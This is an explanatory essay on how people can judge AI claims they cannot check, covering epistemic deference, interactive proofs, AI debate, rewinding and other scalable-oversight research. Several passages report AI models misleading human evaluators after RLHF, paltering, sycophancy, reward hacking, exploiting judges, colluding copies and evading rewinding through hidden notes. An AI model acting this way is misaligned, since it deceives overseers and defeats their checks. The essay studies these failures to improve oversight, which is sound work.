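Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They solved one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

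| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. People can follow this reasoning once they see the moves, even though one of the best players in the world had missed it.

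The study is small, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly have prompted the players to look for odd moves in general. Answers were marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Its results in games are the main reason to think that agreeing with it makes someone a better player. Even after studying the solutions, the grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles.

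### What a layperson can go on

Relying on reasons one cannot check is an old problem. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim without evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert has such evidence. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have fewer true beliefs, so Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

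Hardwig's chain of trust ends with people who have the evidence and understand it. With the retinal network, it ends with a program that has a good record but cannot give reasons for its judgments. Belief may still be justified, but the justification then has to come from that record rather than from an expert's evidence.

Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

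- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who are qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can notice which expert answers objections better. Answering objections well is weak evidence that a person is right, and weaker still for language models, which answer fluently whether or not they are right. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had simulated users object to answers from 14 models without giving new evidence, using remarks such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of 32,340 replies, although they apologised, praised or otherwise sided with the user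 in 85 percent.

GPT-5.2 gave up its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. Some of that difference may be justified, because a weaker model has more mistakes to withdraw. But a user who sees only one conversation cannot tell whether a model keeps its claim because it is right or because it rarely withdraws one. In health advice, the models referred the user to someone else, often a doctor, in 57 percent of replies, but referring users to doctors helps only while doctors know more than the model.

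Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they judge independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI model similarly adds little or nothing, and models from different companies may also share mistakes.

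Credentials stop being useful sooner, because examiners have to know the answers. A medical board can test a doctor only on what the board knows, and a benchmark has the same limit. Examiners can certify that an AI system matches the best human knowledge, but they need outcomes to check anything beyond that, as in the retinal study.

Anyone can judge a source's interests without knowing the subject, by asking who profits if people believe a claim. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. This is too generous, since the companies that train them are under both kinds of pressure, and training may have rewarded answers that please people. It is much harder to find out whether a system has aims of its own.

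Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but they can see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. Someone who has watched several such predictions come true has good reason to believe the next one. When no human expert exists, track records remain more useful than the other kinds of evidence, as long as some of the system's claims eventually become as easy to check as an eclipse.

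### Whether to replace one's own judgment

Suppose a system with a good record gives an answer that conflicts with what a doctor would have concluded. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should pre-empt one's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed alongside them. Lange calls the corresponding view about machines "AI Preemptionism". The argument for it is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will be right less often if you mix your own opinion into its answers than if you simply adopt them.

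Suppose a system gives the right diagnosis 95 percent of the time and a doctor 70 percent, there are only two possible diagnoses, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 32 percent of patients, and the system will be right about 89 percent of those. A doctor who always defers to the system will be right 95 percent of the time, while one who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements will be right only 82.5 percent of the time.

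The doctor's opinion still contains information. The chance that the system is right falls from 95 to 89 percent when the doctor disagrees with it, and rises to 98 percent when the doctor agrees. That difference could affect whether the doctor orders another test before an operation. So the argument from accuracy supports adopting the system's answer, but not ignoring one's own reasons when deciding how confident to be.

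Lange raises three older objections to pre-emption and argues that AI strengthens each one. First, an authority may not know something that the layperson knows, and people are tempted to assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken everything into account. Second, people who already trust a bad authority would have to discard the reasons that could show them it is bad. Third, a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons, so they cannot notice when the diagnosis stops making sense.

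Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people show, such as hesitation or visible errors of logic. This is truer of the retinal network than of current language models, whose answers often include doubts and written reasoning, though that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The alternative in "Epistemic Deference to AI" is to treat an AI's answer as one weighty reason among others. By default the user defers, but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four situations:

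1. the claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
4. the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is good advice for a doctor who knows that somebody has mixed up two patients' photographs, because the 95 percent figure does not apply to the wrong patient's eye. In ordinary cases the advice comes close to pre-emption, because a user who finds none of the four problems defers. Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify for such deference, although narrow medical imaging systems tested in rigorous clinical trials can come close to qualifying.

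For claims that humans cannot check, the condition about validated domains matters most. People validate a system by comparing its answers with outcomes, so nobody has validated it on a kind of claim that nobody can check. A strict reading of Lange's rule would forbid deferring on any such claim, while a looser one allows deference when the new claims are similar enough to the tested ones. How much deference the looser reading allows depends on what counts as similar.

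Whether a machine can be an authority depends partly on the definition. On some accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons. Rico Hauswald argues in "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025) that AI can be an authority in a functional sense. According to Alnasser and colleagues' summary, this is because people stand in much the same relation to AI as to human authorities. They know less than it does, cannot see how it reaches its conclusions, and defer to it. Even if an AI system is an authority in this sense, a user still has to find out whether it is reliable on the question at hand.

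### From checked claims to unchecked ones

If a system was right about 980 of 1,000 checked claims, we can expect it to be right about 98 percent of its unchecked claims only if we assume several things.

- The unchecked claims are no harder for the system. They often are, because training works best where feedback is good.
- The system answers both kinds in the same way. If it can tell which claims people will check, it could learn to be careful only with those.
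- The conditions are the same. A record from one hospital may not hold in another.
- It is still the same system. Developers replace models within months.
- The record is complete. A company that publishes only the successes can make any system look reliable.

Even a small change in conditions can make a model less accurate at the same task. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a model that identified sex correctly in 86.5 percent of photographs from the source that supplied its training data. On photographs from elsewhere, its accuracy fell to 78.6 percent, and among those that showed disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina, it was 69.4 percent. The researchers could measure this drop because the answers were easy to check. When nobody can check a model's claims, its accuracy could fall just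 as far without anyone knowing.

When claims can be checked, but only with a lot of work, people can avoid some of these assumptions by checking a random sample after the system has answered, as they could with merged code. The sample comes from the claims in question, so nobody has to assume that those claims resemble some other set. This doesn't work for forecasts about 2060 or for counterfactuals.

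A harder case involves two AI systems that agree on everything people can check and disagree about the rest. Suppose both advise a government on a new policy, and they gave identical answers to all 1,000 checked questions. One predicts that the policy will do great good within five years, and the other predicts a disaster. Their identical records give no reason to prefer either system. If each draws on more experience than a person could read in a lifetime and cannot justify its view in any other way, a debate between them would not help much, because neither could show a judge the decisive evidence.

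One reply is that the two forecasts must start to differ at some point before the disaster. If the systems agree about the next three months but disagree about month 60, the government can ask both about a date halfway between, and keep halving the interval. About six rounds would narrow the start of the disagreement to a single month. The government could then wait for the earliest outcome on which the forecasts differ. Many disagreements could be checked this way, though this would take time and effort.

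Early differences may be too small to show which system is right, though. If one system gives an event a 50 percent chance and the other gives it 55 percent, a single outcome is only weak evidence for either. Someone who started with even odds would need about 600 independent questions of this kind, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of one system. The systems might also differ only about events that happen after the government has made an irreversible choice.

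Disagreement between the two systems reveals errors even when nobody can tell which system is right. Suppose they answer 100 uncheckable yes-or-no questions and disagree on 40 of them. Exactly one system is wrong in each disagreement, so together they have made at least 40 errors in 200 answers, and their average accuracy is at most 80 percent. At least one of the 98 percent records has therefore not carried over to these questions. Agreement on all 100 questions would not show that the systems were right, because both could have given the same wrong answers.

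### A limit on systems that people trust completely

The sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence" is false if Alice asserts it. So if Alice never says anything false, she will never assert it, and it is true. Bob, who assumes that Alice is always right, can work this out and say so, but Alice cannot.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem about AI systems with a similar argument. It depends on strict definitions of three properties:

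- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving the problem too.

The theorem states that no system can have all three properties. One version concerns deciding whether a computer program always stops. For any system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. G first checks whether the record is a genuine run of A that ends with the verdict "P always stops". If not, G stops at once. If so, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different answer from P's.

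If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that stop. But A can never give that verdict. If a genuine record ended with "G always stops", G could be given that record and a copy of G as inputs. It would then run itself on the same inputs and have to return something different from its own answer, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always stops, although A cannot.

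However, their proof assumes that A is accurate, which is its weak point. If people trust A because of a long run of successes, A might still have an undiscovered flaw, and then G might not stop. Without that assumption, people have shown only that G stops if A is accurate, and a system that could give conditional answers might give that answer too. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is better than AI in general, and there is a sentence like the one about Alice for every person too.

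The theorem is also about the worst case. A could still solve every problem that anyone cares about apart from such constructions, and a successor could solve G, although there would be another program that the successor could not solve. Lowering the standard does not remove the limit entirely. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and only have to give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth. For each of these systems, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 percent, but the system always abstains on it.

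The theorem rules out only a single system that is infallible, known to be infallible, and able to settle every question that people can settle. In practice, people rarely need to assume that a system is never wrong. The doctor in the earlier example defers to one that is right 95 percent of the time, which is consistent with the theorem.

### Checking by a few on behalf of many

Suppose two rival AI companies announce that their models have separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not name the algorithms, and they withhold their methods so that criminals cannot use them. Almost nobody could check such a claim, even with expert knowledge of mathematics.

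The companies could still show their evidence privately to a government's cybersecurity agency, which could then tell the public whether the weaknesses are real. Everyone else would be in the position Hardwig described, with good reason to think that somebody has the evidence.

Goldman's sources of evidence would then support the claim fairly well. Two rivals would have reached similar results independently, although a second agency that confirmed them might only be repeating what the first had told it. Both companies would gain prestige from the announcement, but an agency responsible for a country's security would have little to gain by endorsing an unfounded one. If both companies then hurried to replace their own encryption at some expense, that would suggest they believed what they had said.

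Claims of this kind are well suited to private checking, because a demonstration need not reveal the method. Someone who can break a digital signature system can prove it by forging a signature on a message the checker chooses. A public demonstration would show attackers which system to study, but an agency could run the test privately.

The companies might add that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer encryption standards. A forged signature can prove that a weakness exists, but no demonstration can prove that criminals or a foreign state have not found the same weakness, or that the newer standards have none of their own. A bank that put off changing its own encryption because of these reassurances would be relying on the part of the announcement that is hardest to check.

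## How a weaker judge can test a stronger claimant

An agency can test a company that knows far more about cryptography by asking it to forge a signature on a message the agency chooses. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover, which may be lying, and then accepts or rejects its claim. In a good protocol, an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim, while even the most powerful prover has at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

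Suppose a wine expert claims that two wines taste different, and the judge can't tell them apart. The judge tosses a coin out of the expert's sight to choose which wine to pour, then asks the expert which it is. If the wines differ, the expert gets it right every time. If they are the same wine, the expert can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore give the judge excellent evidence of a difference the judge can't taste.

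### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check of this kind in 1977 for products of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about a billion multiplications by the textbook method. Suppose an AI system supplies a grid *C* and claims it is the product of *A* and *B*. The checker tosses 1,000 coins to make a list *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *t*. Each of these three products takes only about a million multiplications. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct* are the same for every list *t*.

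Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer, *C*, has 51 instead of 50. If the coins give *t* = (1, 1), then *A*(*Bt*) is (41, 93) and *Ct* is (41, 94), so the checker finds the mistake. If they give (1, 0), both calculations produce (19, 43), because the column with the mistake is multiplied by zero. The checker finds the mistake with two of the four possible lists, (1, 1) and (0, 1).

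The check works at least as well on larger grids. If every coin toss is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero both times. Each random list therefore misses a wrong answer at most half the time. The probability that twenty fresh lists all miss it is at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576, and they take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

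This works because the claim is precise, the system commits to it before the test, and the system can't predict the coin tosses. If it knew all twenty lists in advance, it could spread errors along one row of *C* so that they cancelled out in every test, since it would have 1,000 numbers to choose and only twenty equations to satisfy. (Formal proofs need no such secrecy, because a kernel checks every step.)

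### From matrices to a conference timetable

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the idea to people who question a language model. In its main example, a model proposes a conference timetable and claims it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, that no speaker has two sessions at once) and picks one at random. The model points to the relevant entries, and the organiser checks them against the original records.

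The organiser rejects the claim if it fails any check. Each time the claim passes a check, the organiser multiplies a running score by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass that check. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that an organiser who follows these rules accepts a false claim at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the model outputs. The result allows for human mistakes, provided that the organiser has a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly.

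With Freivalds' check and a checker who makes no mistakes, the score doubles at every pass, so five passes are enough to reach 20. The timetable is much harder to test. If it has 100 requirements and one clash, a random draw finds the clash only one time in a hundred. For an organiser who carries out 90 percent of checks correctly, each pass raises the score by less than 1 percent, so reaching 20 takes 332 passes, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once.

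Half of all possible tests will catch one wrong entry in a matrix, but only one in a hundred will catch one clash in a timetable. Many interactive proofs therefore begin by rewriting the claim so that any error affects many of the possible tests. Nobody knows how to do that for most claims in ordinary language. Longer reviews also make true claims less likely to pass, because each extra check is another chance for a tired organiser to see a clash that isn't there.

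Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their rules on people. In their simulations, one model questioned another freely rather than using checks with known error rates. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science, the answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for the rest. Free questioning stopped being useful on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that were too hard for Haiku, which accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25 percent of its right ones.

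### How debate works

Often nobody can list in advance what to check. In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second AI system to find the weak point in a claim.

1. A judge asks a question, and two equally capable AI systems defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer and against the other.
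3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 bills add up to $80,000, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to state a total for each half of the pile. If the overall total is wrong, either the two half-totals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong total, and Alice has to split that half too. After ten rounds they disagree about a single bill, and the judge looks at it. The judge has done ten additions and read one bill instead of 1,024.

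Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Unlike the classic theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover, this result still holds when some steps depend on something outside the computation, such as a human judgment or a database.

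The original theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. A later version, doubly-efficient debate, requires only a realistic amount from the honest debater. One debater works through a long computation and states the probability of each next result. The other can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability, and the judge then examines only that step.

A dishonest debater may also give an argument so tangled that the honest one knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. In the example with the bills, Bob would know that $80,000 was wrong but not which half to pick. Prover-estimator debate, a version from 2025, reduces this problem under some conditions. The opponent assigns probabilities to the steps and doesn't have to locate the flaw exactly.

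Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy is closer to how people use chatbots. In most experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, but in open consultancy it chooses which answer to argue for.

### What the experiments found

Experiments before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker. In the 2018 paper, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels to a judge program. The judge was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when the pixels were random. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people argue about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues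 (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Model judges reached 76 percent, compared with 48 percent without help.

In all three experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, so some of the benefit came from the evidence they passed on. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave model judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

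Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after.

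The judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy to a little above 50 percent. When the final question was about a related matter that the debate had not covered, accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, a change that chance could easily explain. Groups of judges whose votes were weighted by their confidence did better, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

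Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less to correct. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

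*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic may agree or disagree. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with open consultancy in three of five pairs of models, and had no measurable effect in the other two.

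Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after the critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but a developer could test it before relying on debate. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so further rounds made the debate longer without making the judge more accurate.

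### If neither debater is honest

Bob exposes Alice's false total only if he wants to. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that debate assumes one of the two systems will argue for the truth, although people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any system. Supporters of debate can answer that Bob doesn't have to value truth, because he wins by exposing Alice. That is a good answer if the two systems care only about winning, but two copies of one model might share another aim and gain more from letting a false claim pass.

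Guan and colleagues propose a method that needs only one AI system and doesn't assume that it is honest. The verifier saves a copy of the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. Because the system can't remember its earlier answers, it can't adjust later ones to fit them.

In their protocol, the system first does the whole computation and commits to a record of it, including every answer it claims to have received from people or databases. The record is encoded so that an error in the working spreads through it, much as one wrong matrix entry makes many tests fail. The verifier repeatedly rewinds the system to read a few parts of the record, and compares a random sample of the claimed answers with the real sources.

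Checking a random sample of the answers is enough because the method covers only robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers change. If changing 1 percent of the answers can't affect the result, a false result requires more than 1 percent to be wrong, and 300 random checks would miss every wrong answer less than 5 percent of the time. In a test with a simple image classifier, the verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times.

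Many important conclusions are not robust. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken. The answer might depend on a single email, which a random sample would probably miss. Rewinding also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset, as an AI agent with internet access could.

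### True arguments that mislead

A debater can also win honestly and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose two systems debate whether a drug is safe, and the drug is in fact safe. The system arguing for safety could choose true evidence that makes a competing drug look dangerous. The judge would reach the right verdict but come away with a slanted view of the competing drug. The opponent would have little reason to correct this, because doing so wouldn't change who won.

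*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem for doubly-efficient debate. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities because it can only estimate the true ones by sampling. A debater can therefore move each probability slightly up or down depending on some hidden fact. No single error is large enough to lose the debate, but the information the errors reveal can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

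As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent also check several recent rounds for a persistent tilt. This leaves less room for shading but gives the judge more work. Their result shows that a correct verdict is not evidence that the rest of the exchange was harmless. But it is about how much information a debate can carry, and they didn't test whether shading changes what people believe.

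### Knowledge that doesn't come from calculation

Theorems about debate mostly treat the stronger system as a faster computer. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues think an AI system's advantage over people will more likely come from facts it has learned about the world. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that seems intractable in its most general form. Lechner and colleagues suggest it succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

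A debater who has calculated something can show the judge the disputed step, but a system whose judgment comes from millions of examples may have no such step to show. This may be true of the two AI advisers with identical records and opposite forecasts for a new policy.

Lechner and colleagues also point out that training may never find a winning honest strategy, even if one exists. They study debaters who have to learn from verdicts which arguments the judge will accept. They construct problems in which rival debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

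In this model, the judge's errors can greatly increase the number of mistakes made during learning. For any number *d*, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* × *k*. With *d* = 20 and ten wrong verdicts, that would be on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, ten wrong labels need not cause nearly as many. The researchers designed these problems as worst cases, and wrong verdicts may have less effect in real tasks, but human judges do make errors.

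### Judges who start out trusting the answer

The people in the debate experiments usually didn't know which answer the AI system would have given on its own. In practice, people often see its answer first and know that it is usually right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported encouraging results when people simply chatted with a model before answering multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

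| Questions | People alone | Best result for the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist exams | 57 | 66 | 75 |
| Long stories, with five minutes to read | 49 | 67 | 77 |

This experiment is also dated now, and it was small, with results from four people per task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined its transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5, against 5.6 for wrong answers), and accuracy was highest when people hadn't talked to the model at all. The pattern suggests that people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, though longer conversations may have been about harder questions.

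By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the gain. With four options, someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57 percent. If they instead defer on the rest to a model that is right 57 percent of the time, as this one was with a plain prompt, they will score about 76 percent. That is close to the 75 percent that Bowman and colleagues measured, so the gain could have occurred without anyone catching the model in an error.

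The gain comes from knowledge that the people had and the model lacked. Once a model has all the knowledge its judges have, the same strategy adds nothing. This explanation doesn't fit the questions about stories, where nobody had time to read the whole text. For those questions, people seem to have used the model to find passages they could check.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. GPT-4 was right about 75 percent of the time, and the freelancers knew it was usually but not always right. They saw its answer to each question, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

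The group with the list was right 73 percent of the time and the group without it 74 percent, so neither did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. When they found no evidence against an answer, many of them treated that as evidence for it. But the research had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

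Specialists reviewed the list for the questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 percent of its suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer. Better suggestions might have helped, and so might a critic with a reason to find fault. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69 percent of the time, and those who had first read arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in the extended version that these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

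Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy, where a leading model argues for the answer it chooses. The later human experiment by Carro and colleagues was not such a test, because its consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A consultant that chooses its own answer is usually right, so it is harder to improve on.

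### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Training a model on judges' ratings can also make judges less reliable. In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers that the model gave before and after this training. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18.3 points for programs.

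Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, but on the reading questions it learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. Its programs became harder to read and more likely to pass people's simple tests, even when the programs were wrong. The evaluators had little time and might have caught more with longer, but reviewers are commonly short of time wherever AI systems produce more work than people can review.

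*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar effect in AI assistants. After the assistants were trained on human feedback, more than 80 percent of their responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In one set of tasks, they also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). A higher approval rating is therefore poor evidence that a model's claims have become more accurate.

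Debate might make this training safer, because a critic could point out the flaws before the judge gives a reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this with AI judges. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

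AI judges have more time than people, but they may make the same mistakes as the system they judge. "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (Goel et al., 2025) measures this overlap. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so the paper counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same answer about 81 percent of the time. If they agree 93 percent of the time instead, that is about 63 percent of the way from 81 percent to complete agreement, which is a sign of shared mistakes.

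Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If a critic shares a blind spot with the debater it opposes, it will not object to errors that fall there, and a judge with the same blind spot will not notice that an objection is missing. As models improve, a panel of AI systems could therefore become less useful as a check even though each critic is better.

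### Experts who can only rule answers out

Human specialists and AI systems have different blind spots, but each specialist knows only one field. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments, even when no expert knows the right answer.

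Suppose each question has four possible diagnoses, with one specialist for each. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the patient has the disease in that specialist's field. If the specialist says no, the researchers check whether the AI system chose that disease. A correct answer never matches the ruled-out disease, but a wrong answer matches it one time in three, because the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong options.

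The AI system's error rate is therefore three times the share of cases in which its answer matches the ruled-out option. If that happens in 5 percent of cases, the system is wrong in 15 percent and right in 85 percent. With *K* options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one in a share *q* of cases has an estimated accuracy of (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Partial judgments carry less information than full answers, so researchers need more of them for the same precision. With four options and a system that is 85 percent accurate, they need about 3.4 times as many. On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8 percent, close to the 70.4 percent from full answers. On a small set of financial reports with 16 options, it estimated 10.8 percent, compared with 19.4 percent from full answers, and the estimates varied widely between runs. Yin and colleagues also used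 these partial judgments to improve AI agents on three sets of questions.

The experiments used partial judgments generated from known answers, so they tested the statistics and not the specialists. A real heart specialist who wrongly ruled out heart disease would make correct answers look like errors. The method also needs a fixed list of options that includes the right one, and there is no such list for a new scientific theory or a forecast about 2060. It estimates how often a system is right over many questions, so it can give a patient only the odds that a particular diagnosis is correct.

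## Whether the difference from claims about oneself disappears

None of these methods can check every claim. When an AI system claims that a recession would have been worse without a tax cut, people have little evidence beyond the system's record and its word. They have always been in roughly the same position with an AI's claims about its inner states, such as "I find this problem interesting", because outsiders cannot observe those states. If some claims about the world are just as hard to check, that difficulty may no longer be a reason to treat the two kinds of claim differently.

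### The argument for a difference

Petruzella (2025) criticises that reason in *The Inconsistency Critique* but states it carefully. Petruzella objects that people treat AI systems as witnesses on history or law but dismiss whatever the same systems say about their feelings, and then gives the strongest defence of this practice, which can be set out in numbered steps.

1. It is reasonable to rely on a speaker's claims about a subject if a path leads to them from the evidence, through methods that are fairly reliable.
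2. Such a path exists for an AI's factual claims. Historians and scientists studied the evidence and wrote down their findings, and the system learned from what they wrote. Outsiders could in principle audit this path.
3. No such path exists for an AI's claims about its inner states. Its training text describes human experience, which gives it words for such states but no access to any states of its own.
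4. People therefore have grounds for tentative trust in the factual claims and no such grounds for the claims about inner states.

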